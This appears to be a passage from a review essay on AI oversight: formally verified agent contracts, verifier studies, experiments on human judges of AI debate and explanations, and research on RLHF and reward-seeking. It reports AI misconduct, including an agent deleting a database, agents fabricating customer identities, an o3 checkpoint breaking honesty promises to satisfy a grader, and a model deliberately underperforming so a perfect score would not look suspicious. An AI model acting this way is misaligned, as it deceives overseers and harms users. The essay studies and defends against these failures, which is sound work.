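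Such a contract could have stopped Grigorev's agent. Suppose it had prohibited deleting the course platform, and the model of `terraform destroy` had represented the command as removing whatever the state file lists. The agent would have had to prove the command safe for the loaded state file or, if it could not read that file, for every file that might be loaded. Both claims are false, so the command would not have run either way. But if the model had wrongly represented the command as removing only duplicates, the agent could have supplied a valid proof and deleted the database.

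### A trip for 2,000 euros

In the paper's main example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agency's agent. The contract has three conditions:

- The agent never commits more than €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

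A language model produces the ratings, and both sides agree in advance on the model and its instructions. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate €300 for the agency's fee.

In an example session, the agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for €260, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the obligation is false and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock returns the same recorded 5. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900.

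Next the agent downloads its email and finds a message, supposedly from the visa office, telling it to send the passport to a private address. It tries, but the Airlock refuses again because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock only checks whether the action keeps to the contract, so it has no way to detect a commission or a scam and doesn't need one. The agent can't leak the passport another way either, because it never sees the contents.

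The agent also tries to collect the fee while the visa is still pending, and fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa and all three nights are booked, the agent proves that the job is done and the Airlock pays the €300. The family can't object at this point, which protects the agency against a client who refuses to pay but also means that no person approves the final step.

### What the theorem covers and what it assumes

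The main theorem is that the contract's conditions hold at every instant, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The argument is by induction, starting from a state that satisfies the conditions. An accepted proof shows that the conditions hold in every state the model allows during the call, so if the model includes everything that can really happen, the next call also starts in a state that satisfies them. The argument does not depend on how the agent chose its requests, so the theorem covers agents that are careless, hijacked or hostile. If the contract has a deadline, the theorem also guarantees that the Airlock will have started either the payment or a refund by then, but not that the customer will get the holiday.

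To get from the contract's records to safety in the world, Ciliberto and colleagues need seven assumptions. The examples of failure here are mostly hypothetical:

| What must be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that a booking fits the budget |
| The tool models include everything the tools can do | A hotel charges more than the model's maximum |
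| The contract starts within its conditions, and the Airlock's background steps keep it there | The background routine misses the deadline |
| The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Something changes the passport's destination after the check |
| The records describe the world correctly | The log shows a room that the hotel has since given to someone else |
| The conditions provide the protection the parties want | The three nights are in three different cities |
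| The agent has no other way to act | The agent pays a hotel directly with a stored card number |

None of these is about the agent's intentions, so the parties can assess them once and then use any agent. Some are ordinary engineering. For example, the Airlock has to record a payment order before sending it, because the bank may charge the account before the Airlock receives confirmation.

If the assumptions hold, the arrangement meets all three conditions that a guarantee for human approval needs. The agent can act only by submitting its actions, a harmful action has no valid proof, and checking a proof takes no judgment. But "harmful" here means only "contrary to the contract". People have to decide beforehand what to prohibit and whether the models are right, instead of judging each action.

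### Checking claims and ignoring the prose

Two other systems leave the agent's reasoning out of the decision, though neither requires a formal proof from the agent. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deals with problems such as scheduling a battery or deciding which power plants to run. A trusted program can solve these problems but is slow, so a fast but unreliable AI drafts several steps. A trusted verifier simulates them and stops at the first one that breaks a constraint. The system then carries out the longest run of passing steps whose cost is low enough. If there is none, the slow program chooses the next step.

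The cost test uses an estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose this estimate is 100 before a run of steps and 70 after it, and the operator tolerates an excess of 2% over the first estimate. The system then accepts the run if it costs at most 32. A wrong estimate can only waste money, because the safety check does not use it.

One language model with 12 billion parameters broke a constraint in 98% of trials when it controlled the battery directly. With the verifier in place, the system carried out no prohibited step, even when the drafts came from an attacker that knew exactly how the verifier worked. The system rejected all of the attacker's drafts and fell back on the slow program every time, so the attack only removed the gain in speed. On a large power-plant problem, a smaller language model made the whole process almost three times as fast, at 2.1% higher cost.

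These results depend on both an exact test of whether an action is safe and a trusted program that always has a safe action available. A power company may have both, but someone who wants software written or a trip arranged usually has neither. If a trusted program could do the job, the main reason to use the AI would be speed.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent fill in a form instead of writing a proof. The form states which tool the agent is using, on what, for what purpose, how large the effect will be and whether untrusted documents influenced it. The server compares these claims with its own records and then allows the action, sends it to a person or denies it. The agent may add an explanation in prose, but the prose never authorizes anything. For a numerical limit, the test is

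amount requested ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorized

Suppose a user has authorized the export of 100 records. An agent that claims 80 and requests 50 passes this test, but one that claims 10 and requests 50 fails because its request exceeds its claim, even though the user authorized that many. Such a mismatch is useful evidence of a mistake or interference. A deceptive agent can avoid it by filling in the form correctly, so the protection against deception comes from the server's own limits.

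The system let through none of the 96 serious contradictions in tests that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves. This shows that the software follows its rules, but gives little information about attacks its designers did not foresee. In a test adapted from an outside benchmark, the existing controls had already held back all 12 attacks, and the new check only turned those decisions into outright denials.

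### A correct proof of the wrong statement

AI systems have produced more machine-checked proofs in mathematics than in any other field. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Only some of the results had formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

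OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 others within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

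A proof checker catches this kind of error, since a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. The three withdrawn manuscripts therefore very probably had no formal proofs. If they did, those proofs must have covered only part of the argument or proved a different statement from the one in the text.

A checker cannot rule out the second possibility. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an AI writes it formally as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *N* that differ by at most 2". This statement closely resembles the conjecture but has a very short proof, because *p* and *q* can be the same prime and Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. The checker would correctly accept the proof. Only a person who knows what the conjecture means and reads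 the formal statement carefully would notice that the two differ.

That person still has a much easier job than a traditional referee, who has to follow the whole argument. With a checked proof, they only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, which the proof assistant can list. The statement may be a few lines long even when the proof is thousands.

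Mathematicians also largely agree on their definitions and have often studied a problem for decades, whereas people who write contracts for agents usually have to invent the formal statement themselves. They can easily leave something out, as the travel contract shows. As printed, its goal is that a hotel is booked for each of nights 1 to 3 and that the consulate has granted the visa. The goal doesn't specify where the hotels must be, so an agent could book three hotels in three different countries, prove that it had finished and collect the €300.

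Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this type of problem, with the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest that other AI systems could draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for absurd outcomes the contract would permit. A family shown a trip to three countries would know at once what to add. This is a promising use of a critic, because people are much better at recognizing an absurd outcome than at predicting one. But it finds only the gaps that the critic notices and chooses to report. Contracts between people have gaps for the same reason.

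Translating ordinary language into formal statements is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Current models may well do better. A wrong translation is dangerous because every later step can work correctly without revealing the error.

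Some conditions also have no formal translation. Whether a hotel suits a family is a matter of judgment, so the travel contract treats a language model's rating as the truth. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model. The proof would then show that the hotel has a rating of 7, even if the hotel doesn't suit the family.

### Blocking unsafe actions and finishing the job

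*Look Before You Leap* (2026) scores a verifier on how rarely an action it admits takes effect but does something unintended. Because a verifier could do perfectly on that measure by refusing everything, the paper also measures the share of all actions that are admitted and turn out as intended. Some useful checks are simple. Before an agent runs the search command `grep`, for example, a program can confirm that the command is installed, the syntax is valid and every option exists.

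The best-known evidence on this trade-off is discouraging. Dantas and colleagues report that a verifier blocked 94% of agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This result, which they call the verifier tax, comes from one study.

That study is by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. They used two small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, in 2,970 simulated conversations. In some of them, the same model also acted as a verifier, which checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent violations back for revision. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed, and the percentage that they completed without breaking a rule:

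| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. Adding one raised safe completion slightly in three of the four settings. The measurable drawback was extra computation, since agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without.

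The agents mostly broke the rules by making up customer details. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but did not want to give any identifying information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave the agent access to an account.

The 94% figure is also hard to interpret. It comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where an audit found made-up or unsupported details in 93.7% of all conversations. Even if every conversation without a verifier contained such details, about 90% of those with a verifier did too, so the verifier must have checked for a much narrower set of violations than the audit did.

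We can learn little about formal proofs from this study, because its verifier was a language model and its agents were weak by current standards. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing such verifiers with a program that rejects any customer detail that did not come from an earlier lookup. A proof requirement could do the same, and would have stopped the agent from using "John Doe". The agent would then have had to either persuade the customer to identify themselves or give up, and these agents seldom found an acceptable alternative after a rejection.

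Nobody has yet measured how often agents can complete real tasks under proof-carrying contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean but left practical evaluation to future work. An agent may fail because the action is unsafe, because the models are so cautious that no proof exists, or because it cannot find a proof before the proof expires. In interactive-proof terms, the method has excellent soundness if its assumptions hold, but no lower bound on its completeness. AI systems' recent progress in mathematics suggests that finding the proofs will be the easier part, and most obligations in the travel contract need only simple arithmetic or a comparison with a short list.

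### Proofs about a model of the world

The most common objection to provable safety is that a proof is about a mathematical model, and the world may not match it. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, illustrates this with an attack called rowhammer. Suppose someone has proved from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. The program can still flip that cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. The proof contains no mistake, but real transistors do not behave exactly like the ones in the diagram. The book argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but its website does not call for a proof of safety and expresses doubt that one is possible even in principle.

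Ciliberto and colleagues accept that no proof can connect a model to the world. They answer in part that a model can be inaccurate if it errs on the side of caution. A payment model can assume the highest fee the bank is allowed to charge, and a price model can allow for any change up to some limit. A model also needs to cover only what matters to the contract, so a travel contract requires no theory of human behavior. In the rowhammer case, a cautious model could allow the neighbors of any cell in use to change at random. But a designer would include this only after learning that it can happen, and if the model allowed for every imaginable disturbance, the agent couldn't prove anything safe.

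The rest of their answer is that the method makes its assumptions explicit, so the parties can assign responsibility for each one. The bank is responsible for the spending limit, the hotel for keeping the room, and the Airlock's operator for keeping the agent contained. The parties can test an assumption, monitor it or knowingly accept the risk. The studies they cite on formally verified software found failures in the specifications and in the connections to unverified components, which suggests these are the right places to look.

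This is a good reason to let an agent book hotels, since a bank can enforce the budget and the family can survive a lost deposit. It is a much weaker reason to rely on a contract to constrain a system that is better than its designers at finding effects like rowhammer. The theorem covers hostile agents of any intelligence, but only if the models include every effect such an agent can cause.

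## Experiments on how well people judge an AI's arguments

A person still has to decide whether a machine-checked proof proves the right statement, and people are not good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short formal statements about what a piece of code does. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

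Other experiments test whether debate, critiques, explanations or money can improve on such results. Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, recruit people online for a short session and tell them that the AI may be wrong, which in many studies it is half the time. This is a good way to measure whether people can tell a sound argument from an unsound one when they are trying to. It says little about how hard they would try on their five-hundredth routine request, after nearly all the others had turned out fine. (A later section covers that.)

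### One adviser or two

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare debate with. A single consultant argues for an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the early experiments, judges were less accurate after consultancy than after debate. When the judges were human, many of their mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

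Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that, in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so the judges' accuracy fell as the consultants improved. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges and found that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

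The clearest recent comparison with human judges comes from Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite sources and answer questions over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each type. Regrouping the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right gives the following:

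| | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argues for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

When a single consultant argued for a false claim, the judge ended up believing it in 63% of sessions. All the judges had first recorded their own answer. Of those who were right and then heard a consultant argue the opposite, only 49% kept their answer.

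On these figures, judges would be more accurate on average with a consultant than with a debate if the consultant were wrong less than about 30% of the time. That is a reasonable argument for using a single consultant in everyday work. It is much less reassuring about an AI that tries to get a false claim accepted, because then nobody argues for the truth.

These rates also would not hold for routine approvals. If only one claim in 1,000 were false and judges behaved as they did here, they would reject about 430 true claims for every false one they caught, and most people would stop rejecting claims long before they had made that many mistakes.

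*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which gives weaker support for debate than the title suggests. In it, 507 people judged arguments on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each, with no private information. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

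There were only two options, so the debate group had started out worse than chance, and guessing at random the second time would probably have improved its score. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. The evidence is stronger when we include other participants, who read a debate before discussing it in a group. Together, the two groups were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, and those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. The discussions did not improve accuracy, but a confidence-weighted vote of the judges' separate verdicts was right 65.3% of the time.

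Replacing the person with a weaker AI did not reliably help. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

### Persuasive style

A debater can also try to win by exploiting the judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 369 people with debates about detective stories. One AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's argument to make it longer, fill it with jargon, add a logical fallacy or exploit the judge's first impression. On average, this moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study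 was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

This is good evidence that style affects human judges, but it is a poor test of debate. The other side's speeches stayed the same, so it had no chance to point out the fallacy or the jargon. The longer arguments also included an extra reason, so their advantage may not have been purely a matter of style. And the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models. On the other hand, an AI trained to win debates might find tricks that work much better than these. (The next section covers models trained to convince.)

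Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. They interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But there were only four mysteries, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the first two may have been easier. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges who gave explanations.

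### When the AI is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied an AI that was right on three questions out of four, and participants knew it was right most of the time. This setup is more realistic because an overseer seldom faces an AI that is wrong half the time.

In their first study, 192 people talked with an older OpenAI model about questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but it made participants more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges.

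The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and half also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, compared with 75% for GPT-4. About 16 hours of research per person therefore produced no gain over accepting every GPT-4 answer. The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

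An overall score doesn't distinguish wrong approvals from wrong refusals, and the difference matters for safety. A person who catches some wrong answers but rejects just as many right ones also scores 75%. If a wrong approval is much more harmful than a wrong refusal, that person is still useful as an overseer.

### When explanations help

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, in which explanations from a language model saved people time but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that help from an AI improves people's decisions only if it makes the AI's advice easier to check.

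Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not verify the answer at all. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave each person eight very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered half of them incorrectly. Each group saw something different alongside the AI's answer, and the published accuracy figures imply these acceptance rates:

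| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't quite support this, because the gap between the two columns is 21 points both for those arguments and for the full reasoning. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The arguments for and against seem to have made people more reluctant to accept any answer. That is useful if wrong approvals are especially harmful, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

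Fok and Weld's thesis fits the results of a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI fact-checker had rated 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and the researchers gave people the ones it was least sure about. On the 280 most uncertain sentences, people working without the AI's help were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the web pages and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. Seeing this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it where the fact-checker was wrong.

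Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing people two opposing arguments, as in a one-turn debate, neither helped nor hurt. Rahman's debates may have worked better because judges could ask questions over several rounds.

A quotation is useful because a person can compare it with the source. The list of resources that Grigorev never asked for would have been evidence of this kind. But the fact-checker in this experiment was trying to find helpful quotations. A deceptive AI could choose accurate quotations that give the wrong impression.

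The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, those working alone scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped raters, and the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore think developers will have to keep adapting the assistance to the raters' skill.

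Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such measures reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. But these measures are not enough on their own against a persuasive AI. Rahman's judges all answered first, and a wrong consultant still persuaded half of those who had been correct to abandon their answers.

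### Help that makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

A human check adds most when the person catches what the AI misses. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions. Many were close to real oversight work, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters. Without help, the raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

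Other raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%, but they were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 81.2% with this help and 89.7% without it. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

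How much people can add also depends on the task. In this study, unassisted raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the figure was 8.9%, and combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points.

### Judging one step at a time

The debate and sampling protocols ask the overseer to judge only small parts of an argument. In 2020 William Saunders and colleagues tested this approach by showing each judge a single step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

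Shi and colleagues tested a newer way of dividing the work, in which Gemini split each task into parts, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the rest to a person. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Raters who worked this way were right on 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for raters without help.

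Critiques have done better, perhaps because they direct people to a possible flaw instead of offering an answer to accept. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw an AI's critiques. In one test in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46.1% of mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam. People who critiqued its answers reached the right conclusion 53.1% of the time, and those who evaluated its critiques of answers did so 56.3% of the time. The people had been less accurate than the model when they answered the questions themselves, so judging was easier for them than solving.

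These accuracy rates are still far too low for the protocols. In the earlier example of 1,000 labeled complaints, at least 10% of the labels are wrong if the conclusion is false. Suppose the overseer rejects 26% of the sound labels and 49% of the wrong ones, the same rates as the programmers who judged assertions. A random check then fails 26% of the time if every label is sound and 28.3% of the time if 10% are wrong. To tell these cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way, the overseer would need about 4,000 checks with independent errors, or four per label.

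### Paying people to check

Some mistakes may arise because careful checking isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. The person does better to accept if

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Here *P*_AI and *P*_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *λ* is the effort of working out an answer, *γ* is the reward for being right and *β* is the penalty for being wrong. Suppose the reward is 6 pence, there is no penalty, and the effort is as bad as losing 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time on their own should then accept an AI's answer if the AI is right at least 63% of the time.

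In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The others earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for correct answers that they had chosen to work out themselves. The bonus was either 3 pence on every image or 6 pence only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
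|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance, but some people only pretended to solve the images themselves. With a bonus on every image, people chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of them must have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. An employer trying to reward checking would face the same problem of measuring effort.

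The targeted bonus looks better, especially on images where people usually beat the AI. Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy are statistically significant. But with only 60 people in each group, chance could ordinarily produce differences of this size, including the gain of about seven points. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, and they finished about 24 images on average instead of 25.

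Recchia and colleagues found that offering money had no effect. They told half the participants in their first study about a possible £6 bonus, but participants were unlikely to earn it. Another AI had to imitate the participant's way of questioning the model and improve its own score by at least ten percentage points, which never happened.

Many studies of how people use AI advice offer no reward for accuracy. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments with online workers and found 41 that mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. Participants in such studies may rely on the AI more than someone would whose job depended on the decision. Paying for accurate checking is harder for an employer than for these researchers, who already knew the right answers. The employer would have to find out later which approvals were mistakes, or plant some harmful requests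 among the real ones.

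## Experiments on what training does to explanations

Developers who train an AI on people's approval have the same problem as an employer who wants to pay for accurate checking. They want to reward explanations for being true, but often they know only whether somebody accepted them. The reward then depends on the column of this table and not on the row:

| | Convinces the overseer | Does not convince the overseer |
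|---|---|---|
| True explanation | Reward | No reward |
| False explanation | Reward | No reward |

Approval is an incentive-compatible reward only if a false explanation never has a better chance of acceptance than a true one. Suppose a share *c* of a model's explanations are true, and the overseer accepts a share *t* of the true ones and a share *f* of the false ones. The approval rate is then

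*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*

Training can raise this rate by making more explanations true or by making the false ones more convincing. Each extra percentage point of true explanations adds *t* − *f* points of approval, and each extra point of *f* adds 1 − *c*. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, so *t* − *f* was 0.23. At those rates, if half of a model's explanations are true, an extra point of *f* adds 0.5 points of approval, while an extra point of true explanations adds 0.23. Increasing the share of true explanations adds more than increasing *f* only when that share is above 77%.

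Whether training produces honest explanations or persuasion also depends on which is easier to learn. But persuasion gains the most approval on questions that the model often gets wrong and the overseer judges badly, where the overseer most needs an honest explanation.

### Training on human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

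One small model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from a predictor of human ratings, trained either on judgments of similar arguments or on users' general preferences between chatbots. Another model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a predictor, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark. These tests resembled the ones people wrote for themselves in a pilot study. 35 freelancers judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether each one came from before or after the training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

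| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The columns for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions do not explain the increase there. The evaluators also did not try less hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

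The trained model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find.

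Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the study's best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The percentages do not carry over to a modern agent and a careful reviewer, because the models were tiny by current standards and the three-minute limit was severe. But any training that rewards the approval of people in a hurry creates the same incentive.

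### Models that aim at the grader

A model can learn to produce whatever its training rewards without any concept of reward, or it can learn to work out what the grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second behavior reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares its developers' goals whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

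To separate them, Højmark and colleagues gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behavior differed in the direction of what each had been taught the grader preferred.

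They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion hardly changed its behavior. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it honest most of the time, even though they also said that the company's leadership preferred completion.

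A similar trend appeared when the documents concerned harmless programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. Its choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

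These results support the assumption in mechanism design that an AI responds to rewards, but they show why that assumption is not enough to guarantee safety. The late version of o3 was honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Such a model has no reason to stay honest if it thinks nobody is grading it, or if a false explanation would satisfy the grader just as well. An agent may treat the person who approves its actions as another grader to satisfy.

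Højmark and colleagues measured this mostly on coding tasks, in versions of the model that OpenAI never released. They cite signs of similar behavior in newer models. In one case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model had accessed the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Opus 4.8, a detector that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

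*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, from Apollo Research, offers a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This does not settle how much they seek reward, since a reward-seeking model would also cheat less if it expected graders to catch it.

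### Measuring whether explanations are faithful

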